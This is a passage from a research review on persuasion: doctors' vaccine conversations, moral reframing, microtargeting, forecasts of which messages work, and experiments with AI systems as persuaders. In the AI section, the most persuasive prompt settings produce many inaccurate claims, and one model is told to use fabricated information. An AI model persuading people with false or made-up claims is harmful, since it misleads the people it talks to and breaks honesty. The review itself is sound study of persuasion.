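The first two rows may exaggerate the effect of the training because the groups started at different levels. Patients of doctors trained in the empathetic interview averaged 3.97 on attitudes beforehand, compared with 5.42 for patients of untrained doctors. People who start low have more room to rise, and some of them would have scored higher the second time even if their doctors had not been trained. The last two rows are adjusted for starting scores and for similarities among patients of the same doctor.

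After that adjustment, neither method had a significant effect on attitudes. The empathetic interview still raised willingness to be vaccinated, while the increase with motivational interviewing narrowly missed significance. The order reversed for appointments. Fasce and colleagues found that patients of doctors trained in motivational interviewing were more likely to book a vaccination than patients of untrained doctors, an increase of 34%. The increase with the empathetic interview was 28%, which narrowly missed significance. Appointments were the trial's closest measure of vaccination, because nobody checked whether patients kept them.

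With only ten doctors in each group, differences between the methods on particular measures are weak evidence that one works better. A more important doubt is whether the training caused any of the gains. The doctors chose their own groups based on whether they were free on the day of the course. They didn't know what it would teach, but doctors who give up a weekend day for training may differ from those who don't. One doctor in the empathetic group also told interviewers about choosing which patients to talk to, "to have something to discuss with them", although the researchers had asked each doctor to invite the first ten eligible patients.

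The trained doctors also received short guides to the two vaccines, with the main facts and answers to common misconceptions, while the untrained doctors did not. So even if the training worked, the trial can't show how much of the effect came from a better manner and how much from better information. Holford's experiments give some reason to think the information mattered.

Patients of the untrained doctors were just as satisfied with their conversations, and half of them booked a vaccination, a high share given that the researchers had recruited them because they were hesitant. In interviews, these doctors said they had spent far longer than usual on the subject and that patients seemed pleased to be heard. One said it was the first time since taking over the practice that they had had time to talk about such things.

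A long conversation with one's own doctor may thus account for much of the effect, whatever technique the doctor uses. Doctors have little time, and Fasce and colleagues add that a single course seldom changes how they practise without later supervision. They recommend two further comparisons, one to measure what a dedicated conversation achieves without special training, and one between the empathetic interview and a conversation in which the doctor corrects the patient and gives the facts without the empathy.

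## Experiments on fitting a message to its listener

Tailoring means changing a message to fit what the persuader knows about the listener. A doctor can ask a patient what worries her about a vaccine, but a campaign writing to a million voters usually has to guess from their party, age or neighbourhood. Prediction 3 is that a tailored message persuades better than a general one. This can be true only if different people respond best to different messages and the persuader can tell which message suits whom. A persuader who guesses wrongly may do worse than one who sends everyone the same message.

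### One policy argued from two sets of values

The best-known form of tailoring in politics is moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of the listener's moral values rather than one's own. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who did the main early experiments, drew on moral foundations theory. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025), in *Moral reframing accuracy is enhanced through an educational intervention*, explain that the theory divides moral concerns into several domains, including care for people who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Liberals tend to stress care and fairness. Conservatives put less stress on care than liberals do, and more on loyalty, authority and purity.

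An advocate of same-sex marriage arguing from fairness might say that gay couples pay the same taxes as everyone else and deserve the same rights. One arguing from loyalty might say that gay couples are proud Americans who serve in the armed forces and raise families, and that marriage ties them more closely to the nation. In experiments that Feinberg and Willer published in 2015, conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after an argument from loyalty than after one from fairness. Liberals supported military spending more after an argument from fairness than after one from loyalty or authority.

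Reframing can also reduce support for a candidate. Voelkel and Feinberg (2018), in *Morally reframed arguments can affect support for political candidates*, tested this with the candidates in the 2016 presidential election. Conservatives' support for Donald Trump fell more when arguments against him appealed to loyalty than when they appealed to fairness, while liberals' support for Hillary Clinton fell more when arguments against her appealed to fairness. According to Selterman and colleagues, several studies attribute such effects to listeners' sense that the position fits their existing values. Reframing usually narrows the gap between liberals and conservatives without closing it.

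These comparisons don't quite test prediction 3, because they compare two moral arguments with each other rather than with the best single message for everybody.

### Repeating the experiments

Researchers have tested moral reframing most often on environmental issues. In 2013 Feinberg and Willer reported that liberals and conservatives no longer differed significantly in their environmental attitudes after a message about purity illustrated with pictures of disgusting pollution and rubbish. *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (2025) repeated the test with 699 Turkish speakers and only partly reproduced the findings.

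Wolsko and colleagues (2016), in *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, reported that appeals to conservative values made American conservatives more favourable to protecting the environment. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, repeated that work and registered their plan in advance. In both studies, the appeals did not bridge the divide between liberals and conservatives in attitudes or intentions.

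The largest test is a megastudy, a single experiment that compares many messages. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. The journal accepted their plan in principle before seeing any results, so disappointing results could not prevent publication. Feinberg, Willer and Christopher Wolsko co-authored the study, so it is hard to dismiss as the work of the method's opponents. Six of the ten messages changed several attitudes, by between 1 and 4 percentage points, and none raised donations to environmental causes. The effects differed little between the parties, although a message built on one side's values should work better on that side.

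However, ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most cited climate messages*, a short summary of the study, lists an appeal to protect the purity of American land among the messages with a large positive effect. The purity argument may therefore be persuasive to liberals and conservatives alike. If so, Feinberg and Willer found a persuasive message but were wrong about whom it persuades.

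A meta-analysis that pooled 76 climate experiments with 76,033 participants in the United States supports the same conclusion. The average effect was 0.08 standard deviations, and neither the type of message nor the audience's party made a significant difference. This evidence about tailoring is indirect, because most climate messages address everyone.

Kodapanakkal and colleagues (2022) found that people who read moral arguments about new technologies became less willing to compromise. A campaign that uses moral arguments could therefore win supporters but make the question harder to settle, and counting supporters would not reveal this.

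### Listening for a voter's values

In all of these experiments, researchers guessed the listener's values from the listener's politics. In *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, Kalla, Levine and Broockman (2022) tried asking instead. They worked with Planned Parenthood of Northern New England, which provides contraception and abortion and campaigns for access to both. Its 52 canvassers talked to 1,034 voters about abortion. Each canvasser asked about the voter's views, listened for the moral value behind them, and then argued from that value. If a voter kept returning to fairness, for instance, the canvasser might say that "it is only fair that women are supported in their decisions".

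The conversations had large effects on voters' interest in taking action and a weaker effect on their opinions about abortion policy. Selterman and colleagues describe the second effect as a significant increase in support, but Kalla, Levine and Broockman themselves speak only of "some evidence" of change. A voter can become keener to act on an opinion she already held, which is useful to a campaign but doesn't show that tailoring changes the minds of people who disagree.

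This result is more interesting because stories failed to persuade voters in the earlier doorstep canvass on abortion. That canvass might have failed because it didn't argue from the voter's own values. But the two trials used different canvassers and scripts, so the comparison is only suggestive. According to Selterman and colleagues, canvassers in the later trial gave voters either a standard message supporting abortion rights or the reframed one. Comparing those two messages would be much better, provided the standard message was strong.

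### Most people's top value was the same

*Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 3,455 participants. They compared climate change messages that matched a person's actual top moral value with messages based on a presumed one. Two of the samples matched the census and were politically balanced.

Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. This is consistent with moral foundations theory, which describes differences between groups. Suppose a typical liberal rates care at 9 out of 10 and loyalty at 4, while a typical conservative rates care at 7 and loyalty at 6. Conservatives then value loyalty more than liberals do, and value care less, as the theory holds, yet both groups put care first. A persuader who knows only how the groups differ might send the conservative a message about loyalty, which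 that person values less than care.

Across the political spectrum, messages that matched a person's top value modestly increased concern about the climate, support for climate policy and the belief that action can make a difference. Messages that assumed the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives, possibly because people notice when someone addresses them as a type. Backfires are rare in the survey experiments that Coppock reviewed, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

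Matching the message to the person helped, as prediction 3 implies. But if most people put care first, a message about care sent to everybody already fits most of them, so tailoring can improve results only for the rest.

### Microtargeting

Campaigns seldom know which value matters most to a person, but they do have data on party, age and sex. Microtargeting uses this data to choose which message each person sees. How much it can gain depends on what it replaces. Suppose a campaign has two messages and an audience split equally between Democrats and Republicans, and each message shifts opinion by the number of points shown here.

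| Who sees what | Democrats | Republicans | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A to everyone | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Message B to everyone | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| A or B at random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A to Democrats, B to Republicans | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| The same, with a quarter of each party misidentified | 4.25 | 3.75 | 4 |

Targeting beats choosing a message at random by a full point, but it beats sending everyone message A by only half a point. If the campaign's data put a quarter of the voters in the wrong party, that half-point advantage disappears.

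Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, made the same comparison with real messages. They first ran surveys to learn which messages worked best, overall and for different kinds of people. According to *Political micro targeting*, a summary of the study by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they then randomly divided more than 5,000 people into four groups. One group saw messages chosen to suit their characteristics, another saw a random choice from the same messages, a third saw the single message that had done best in the surveys, and the fourth was a control group.

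On immigration, the targeted messages did better than the alternatives. The benefit varied considerably between the two main policies that Tappin and colleagues studied, and it was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common campaign situation. Using more information about each person didn't increase the benefit. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting on one attribute gave "just as much persuasive advantage" as targeting on several. He also said, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works," but that understates the immigration result.

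Extra attributes might not help because each one shrinks the groups on which messages are tested. Imagine that a campaign tests ten messages on 6,000 people, with 600 people seeing each. Splitting those 600 by two parties, two sexes and three age groups leaves 50 people in each combination. If opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, the average of 50 answers has a standard error of about 3.5 points (25 ÷ √50). The messages may differ by only a point or two, so the one that scores best among young Republican women will often have done so by chance.

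Tom Stafford, who writes a newsletter on persuasion and reasoning, reanalysed data from an experiment that matched advertisements to people's personalities. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, he shows that people differed enormously in how persuasive they found the advertisements, and that some advertisements were clearly better than others. Matching made far less difference than either the person or the advertisement. AI systems can write a new message for each reader, but they have not clearly increased the gain from matching. Neither *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* nor *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that tailored messages beat the best generic one.

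### Few people can tell which message will work

Most persuaders choose a message because it seems likely to work, without running experiments first. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured how good such judgements are. They collected 172 written messages on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana, cancelling student debt and increasing border security, from sources like advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. They then measured how well each message worked in a survey experiment with 23,167 people, some of whom saw messages on three issues while a control group saw none.

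They then asked 1,524 political professionals and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public overestimated how easy other people were to persuade, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the professionals' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Neither long experience nor expertise on the issue helped. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) adds that 91% of the professionals said they were directly involved in developing messages. Kalla advises testing messages instead of relying on a "gut feeling".

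Forecasters did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, which asked 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople to predict how well seven messages about face masks would work on Republicans and on Democrats. The forecasts correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. All three groups overestimated the effects. The political result carries more weight because it covers 172 messages rather than seven, but it may not hold in every field.

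Part of the difficulty may be that theories of persuasion explain so little of why one message beats another. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed every experiment that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 on Swayable, a platform for testing advertisements. The 146 experiments tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 respondents. In 2018 races, the average advertisement moved voting intentions by 2.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between advertisements, so a fairly good one might have moved them by 3.8 points and a fairly poor one by 0.8.

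Research assistants coded each advertisement for features that scholars or campaigners thought important, including negative tone, appeals to anger or enthusiasm, testimonials, new facts about the candidate, and pushiness. Hewitt and colleagues found at best limited evidence that any of these mattered, and features that predicted success in 2018 failed to do so in similar races in 2020. These results support neither the theory that pushy messages provoke resistance nor the view that information is always what persuades people.

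Hewitt and colleagues conclude that campaigns may do best by spending more than a tenth of their media budget on experiments. Several of the researchers worked for Swayable, which sells such experiments, but the study's estimates of how much advertisements differ support the advice.

Moral reframing is harder for a persuader than these forecasts were, because the persuader must predict what will work on a particular kind of person. Feinberg and Willer found that 85% of conservatives and 64% of liberals could pick out the reframed argument as the more persuasive one. Selterman and colleagues tested whether training helps, using Perspectives, an online course of five to eight half-hour lessons on moral differences and difficult conversations. In a randomised trial, students who had finished the course were better at recognising reframed arguments than those still on the waiting list. But two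 of the three researchers work for the institute that created the course, and recognising a reframed argument on a test isn't the same as persuading someone with it. The course also teaches moral foundations theory, so a student could learn more about the average conservative and still misjudge the one they are talking to.

### How well people know the other side

In 2022, 69% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that people in the other party were closed-minded. *Voters vastly underestimate the open-mindedness of their political rivals* (Petrova, 2026) describes research by the psychologist André Mata at the University of Lisbon and colleagues at Linköping University. Their first two studies surveyed 198 people in Portugal and 402 in Sweden, and RexMolón's *Los votantes subestiman la apertura mental de sus rivales políticos* gives a total of 1,320 participants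 across the research. People rated their political opponents as far less willing to listen to opposing opinions than those opponents rated themselves. When participants learned about this gap, they became more willing to talk to the other side.

Some of the gap may come from self-flattery, since most people like to think of themselves as open-minded. Their opponents' lower estimates could therefore be closer to the truth. But whichever estimate is more accurate, a persuader who assumes that nobody on the other side will listen never begins the conversation, much as some of the Australian doctors had given up on parents who refused vaccines. Naive realism would lead people to make this assumption.

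People misjudge their opponents in other ways too. In eight studies, Puryear, Kubin and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans overestimate how many of their opponents approve of obvious wrongs such as embezzlement (*People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*). *Political polarization* found that partisans overestimate how many of their opponents know the stories that their own side's news outlets carry.

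Two other studies seem to disagree about how well people understand the other side. *We're Bad at Understanding Our Political Opponents* (Nautilus, 2024) reports on an online survey of 256 people born and living in the United States, who were poor at predicting the beliefs of people with different politics. But *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, 2025) found a good deal of mutual understanding in Britain. In that study, 1,200 people from opposite sides of three contested topics gave reasons for and against their own position, and people on the other side then rated the reasons. Participants passed if opponents agreed with their reasons at least as much as with reasons from the opponents' own side. Many people passed on all three topics, and those who passed were more open-minded towards their opponents.

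A difference between the tasks could explain the results. Brand's participants had to know the arguments for a position, which anyone can pick up from the news, whereas the American participants had to know what particular people believed. A vegetarian might explain very well why people eat meat without knowing which of those reasons matters to her brother.

### Asking and guessing

The evidence favours asking listeners what they value over guessing from their group. Reinero and colleagues provide the most direct support. Their messages helped when they matched the person's actual top value, but did harm among moderates and conservatives when they rested on a false assumption about it. The failed replications mostly relied on guesses about what conservatives value. Guessing can still work when it is based on data, as it did for the immigration messages in Tappin and colleagues' experiment,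 though the gains were uneven and required only one fact about each person.

Asking can also mislead, since the British study of attitude roots found that the arguments people accept may reveal little about why they object. Still, a persuader will probably learn more by asking what matters to the listener than by treating each objection as a clue to a hidden motive.

This may also explain why good listening made no difference in the trial by Santoro and colleagues but seems to have helped in the Planned Parenthood trial. Santoro and colleagues' canvassers told the same kind of story however well they listened, while the Planned Parenthood canvassers used what they heard to choose their argument. No single experiment has yet compared these two uses of listening.

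Asking people what they value takes a conversation, and conversations are expensive. A campaign that can't afford them will probably do better to test several messages and send everyone the best one than to tailor messages to stereotypes. A trial could measure how much the conversation adds by randomly assigning people to hear an argument based on the value they had named, an argument based on the value their party supposedly holds, or the general argument that did best in earlier tests.

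## Experiments with AI systems as persuaders

Researchers who work with human persuaders struggle to change one thing at a time. A canvasser told to leave out the facts may also sound less sure of herself, and a warmer canvasser may talk for longer. With an AI system, researchers can change one line of its written instructions, called a prompt, randomly assign participants to each version, run thousands of conversations at little cost and keep every transcript. The listeners are still people, so these experiments can show what overcomes human resistance. They are a weaker guide to what a human persuader could achieve, because no human knows as much or writes as fast.

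### Evidence chosen for each believer

The work began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. An AI system summarized each account in one statement, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Some participants, chosen at random, then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory with evidence that addressed their own reasons. The control group discussed something unrelated with the AI.

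Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 20%, so a believer who began at 80 would typically have ended near 64. The effect lasted at least two months and appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier corrections had been too weak and too general, whereas many psychologists had thought that conspiracy theories satisfy needs that evidence can't address.

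The published study contained errors. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding mistake added stray rows to the public data. The researchers say that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. In September 2026 they released corrected data, with samples of 748 and 1,346 people. New experiments have also reproduced the main effect, which supports it more strongly than a reanalysis of the old data.

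### Removing one ingredient at a time

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports experiments with 2,193 American adults on why the conversations work. In the first experiment, 1,290 believers each had one of eight versions of the conversation. The baseline version closely copied the 2024 method, and the others each changed one feature.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Average drop in belief (0–100 scale) |
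|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Inform only | The prompt told the AI to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Short replies | The prompt told the AI to be as brief as it could while still persuading | 13.8 |
| Debate | Participants read that the conversation was a debate | 11.9 |
| Open persuasion | Participants read beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| General statement | Participants rated a statement of the theory that left out the evidence they had cited | 13.3 |
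| Early rating | Participants rated their belief before writing out their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | The prompt barred evidence, counterargument and reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts differed detectably from the baseline. Learning the AI's aim should have weakened the effect if people had changed their minds because the AI seemed neutral, but it did not detectably do so. If long replies had overwhelmed people, short replies should have done worse, but with half as many words the average drop in belief was, if anything, larger. The "general statement" and "early rating" versions tested whether the effect came from how belief was measured. For instance, someone might give up one piece of evidence mentioned in the statement while still believing the theory.

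Without facts, the AI still told participants the theory was false, but relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its opening messages, it acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked the participant to think about the people affected, such as the victims of the 11 September attacks. These conversations averaged fewer than one specific factual claim, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

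Another AI system rated the opening messages for the persuasion strategies they used. The version without facts built as much rapport as the baseline and used more empathy and more stories, but it had little effect. The "inform only" version built far less rapport than the baseline, yet it worked just as well. This counts against prediction 2, that lowering threat persuades where argument alone does not. But the AI was polite even in its plainest version, and Costello and colleagues did not test one that mocked the believer.

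People whose belief had fallen mostly credited the AI's facts and logic. These self-reports are weaker evidence, since people are often wrong about why they changed their minds.

With 127 to 164 participants in each altered version, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference from the baseline of about 6 to 7 points, which is more than half of the baseline effect. It would probably have missed a feature that contributed 3 points. When participants knew the AI's aim, for example, the estimated effect was 1.8 points smaller, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points smaller to 2.5 points larger. Costello and colleagues therefore conclude that none of these features is necessary for a large effect. Each may still contribute a little.

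The prompt that removed facts also removed sources and reasoning, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most.

The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was necessary. Some participants had the full dialogue, some received a single message written in reply to what they had said about their belief, and a control group chatted about something else, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 in the control group. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the single message had about 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.6 points between the dialogue and the single message.

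Among people who began above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it after the dialogue, compared with 17% after the single message and 1.5% in the control group. For these beliefs, one well-aimed reply produced most of the dialogue's effect, whereas street epistemologists and deep canvassers rely on questions and summaries over many turns.

### Beliefs that matter and beliefs that friends share

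If people defend beliefs to protect their identity or their friendships, evidence should fail most often when a belief is central to their outlook or when the people around them share it. Costello and colleagues tested both ideas. In the first experiment, 320 people who called their theory very or extremely important to their view of the world had one of the versions of the dialogue that included facts, and their belief fell by 8.0 points on average. In the second, the dialogue lowered belief relative to the control group by 9.8 points among people who rated their theory that important and by 14.7 points among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

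The second experiment also asked participants how many people close to them had said they agreed with the theory. The answers did not reliably predict how much the dialogue lowered belief. Among the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement, it still lowered belief by 7.3 points relative to the control group, compared with about 13 points in the whole sample.

Both patterns lean in the direction that McRaney and Kahan would expect, and the estimates are too imprecise to dismiss them. The data on friends are compatible with an effect up to 19 points smaller for someone whose friends all agree than for someone whose friends don't. But the results do rule out the idea that evidence can't move such people at all. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has also reported that short AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, which can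 be closely tied to religious and ethnic identity.

Participants answered anonymously, so nobody in their lives would learn they had changed their minds. Charlie Veitch, by contrast, announced his change of mind in public and lost his donations. The experiments show that people can revise a shared belief in private, but not whether they would admit it to their friends.

Trust in the source had a modest effect. Costello and colleagues pooled this experiment with the two from 2024 (2,594 people in total) and found that each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI added about 2 points to the drop in belief. Among people well below average in trust, belief still fell by 10.7 points relative to controls. In the earlier example of the health agency, a distrustful listener hardly changed her mind because she had only the agency's word to go on. The AI gave reasons that people could judge for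 themselves, which probably made trust less important.

### Seven hundred political issues

Conspiracy theories make factual claims, and people have spent decades collecting evidence against the famous ones. Political opinions depend more on values. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied political opinions in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 positions on political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with an AI that argued for it. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

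The researchers randomly assigned the AI one of eight prompts. One told it to present plenty of facts and evidence. Others told it to use storytelling, moral reframing or deep canvassing. A basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the information prompt worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt. However, an AI has no life story to exchange, and a deep canvass spends much of a short conversation on questions, so we learn more from this about how well an AI can imitate these methods than about how well they work for a practised human canvasser.

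Prompts that led the AI to make more factual claims also tended to persuade more, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers randomised the prompts but not the number of claims, so other features of the information-heavy prompts could have contributed.

A separate test strengthens the evidence for a link between factual claims and persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which of several draft replies would change the listener's mind most, then had the AI send that reply. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive. The chosen replies also contained more factual claims, although the training had rewarded only changes of opinion.

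Personalization added little. The researchers tried three methods:

- giving the AI the person's starting opinion and written explanation of it
- training the AI on conversations that included such details, along with facts such as age and party
- letting the model that chose between draft replies see the same information

Together these methods raised the effect by 0.43 points, on a base of 8.5, and none added more than 1 point. This fits the small gains that Tappin and colleagues found from microtargeting. But an AI without personal information could still read whatever the listener wrote during the conversation. The comparison therefore measures the effect of knowing about listeners in advance, beyond what they reveal while talking.

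The most persuasive settings also produced less accurate claims. An AI system with access to web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample. With the information prompt, 62% of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The combination of settings that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive moved opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims made with this combination were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

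The AI's claims in the 2024 conspiracy dialogues were much more accurate. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of them as true and none as false. An AI arguing against a famous conspiracy theory has plenty of true evidence to draw on, while one that has to keep producing facts for one side of a policy dispute may run out of true ones sooner.

The errors look more like a by-product of making an AI produce many claims quickly than a cause of the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

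### Against debating champions and canvassers

If a large supply of information is what persuades people, an AI should be more persuasive than even very skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants discussed one of ten policy positions by text message with a human or an AI, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

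| Persuader | Number of people | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | – | about 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their past conversations had shifted the listener's view, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

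The researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length. In the first experiment, it had written 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under the new limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. On a 100-point scale, listeners rated its arguments 12 points weaker and how much they had learned 12 points lower, while their sense that it understood them fell by about 7 points.

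The limit on speed and length reduced everything the AI could write, so the effect of making fewer claims can't be separated from the effect of writing less overall. The number of claims also doesn't fully explain persuasiveness, because the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation and were still as persuasive as an AI that made 12.

These results may be compatible with *Just the Facts*, which found no loss of persuasion from shorter replies, because that study removed a smaller share of the claims. Its short replies about conspiracy theories still contained two-thirds of the usual claims, while the slowed AI made only a third as many as before. Persuasion also rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 mattered about as much as going from 20 to 40. On that pattern, losing a third of the claims would reduce persuasion only slightly,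 and *Just the Facts* could easily have missed the difference.

In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts. This comparison is only suggestive because the persuaders chose their own approach, but it agrees with Santoro and colleagues' finding that good listening did not change more minds.

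Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Whether listeners felt a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were false.

Most of the change in opinion faded. Five to ten months later, the researchers recontacted 2,782 people from the first three experiments. Among them, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

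### Changing opinions and getting people to act

Information has a smaller advantage when the aim is action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), an AI tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Signing meant giving the campaigning organisation a name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

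The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was the best way to change opinions but the least effective way to win signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Getting the person to plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points, and an AI that was free to combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Information therefore changed behaviour as well as attitudes, although the result is sometimes summarised as showing that it changed only attitudes.

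Across versions of the AI, the effect on support for a petition had almost no correlation with the effect on signing it (0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second). With only 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. Someone who already opposes nuclear weapons doesn't need more reasons to oppose them, but may need a prompt to act now.

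This result resembles that of the Planned Parenthood trial, which also changed voters' interest in taking action more than their opinions. It is also the finding from the AI experiments that best fits Girish Gupta's complaint that giving people facts changed nothing, since Gupta mostly wanted action.

Facts can still lead to action when they concern what the action will achieve. In the fourth experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans*, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations accomplish. People who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and people who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test the AI with a different strategy,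 so its knowledge, speed or longer messages, rather than its strategy, could explain the gap. About four and a half months later, neither group's conversations had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Answering a person's own reasons

These experiments give the least support to the strong version of the claim, that evidence hardly matters. Evidence shifted the views of firm believers in conspiracy theories and people who opposed a policy, and removing it took away most of the effect. These results make Prediction 1, that evidence alone fails or backfires, hard to maintain.

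Whether the AI experiments support the middle version of the claim, that understanding resistance adds a great deal to what evidence achieves, depends on what "understanding" means. It can mean diagnosing a hidden motive, such as a threatened identity, and shaping the message around it. The experiments give this little support, since moral reframing, rapport and personal data all added little or nothing. It can also mean finding out a person's reasons for a belief and answering them. In every successful conspiracy dialogue, the AI did this by replying to what participants had written about why they were convinced.

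To do that, an AI needs at least a simple model of what the listener believes, on what grounds, and which facts would count against those grounds. Pennycook says in *Conversations with AI chatbots can reduce and reverse conspiracy theory beliefs* that earlier debunkers had to "guess what people's actual beliefs are". The former conspiracy theorist who complained that journalists had ignored the film's most convincing points was describing the same failure.

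*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this kind of modelling matters. The researchers recruited Americans within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and of the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In the first case 472 participants held conspiracy beliefs about the event, and in the second 1,042 did. Some of them discussed their belief with an AI, some read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, and others discussed whether cats or dogs make better companions.

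Compared with the chat about pets, the AI dialogue lowered belief by about 7 points in both studies, while the list of facts lowered it by only about 1 point. Very little was known about Trump's attacker at the time, and the AI's replies about him relied less on facts than its replies about older conspiracy theories did. The AI more often stressed how much was still unknown, or asked what evidence would change the person's mind. So an AI can move believers somewhat even when it has few facts to offer, by questioning whether their own evidence supports the conclusion, much as street epistemologists do.

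Unlike the dialogue, the list addressed everyone at once, was easier to ignore, and gave people no way to reply. The single-message result in *Just the Facts* suggests that being able to reply explains only a modest part of the gap, so the fit between the evidence and the person's reasons may explain more of it. The 707-issue study is evidence against this, because giving the AI a person's written explanation in advance hardly helped. The studies' different topics may explain the conflict. A new argument can increase someone's support for a policy without addressing their old reasons, but a man who thinks that jet fuel could not have brought down the towers will probably keep thinking so until someone explains how heat weakens steel.

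No experiment described here has isolated the effect of rebutting a person's own reasons for a belief. Researchers could do this by giving half the believers in a theory a rebuttal of their own reasons and the other half an equally good rebuttal written for a different believer in the same theory. If both worked equally well, good evidence would be enough without asking people why they believe.

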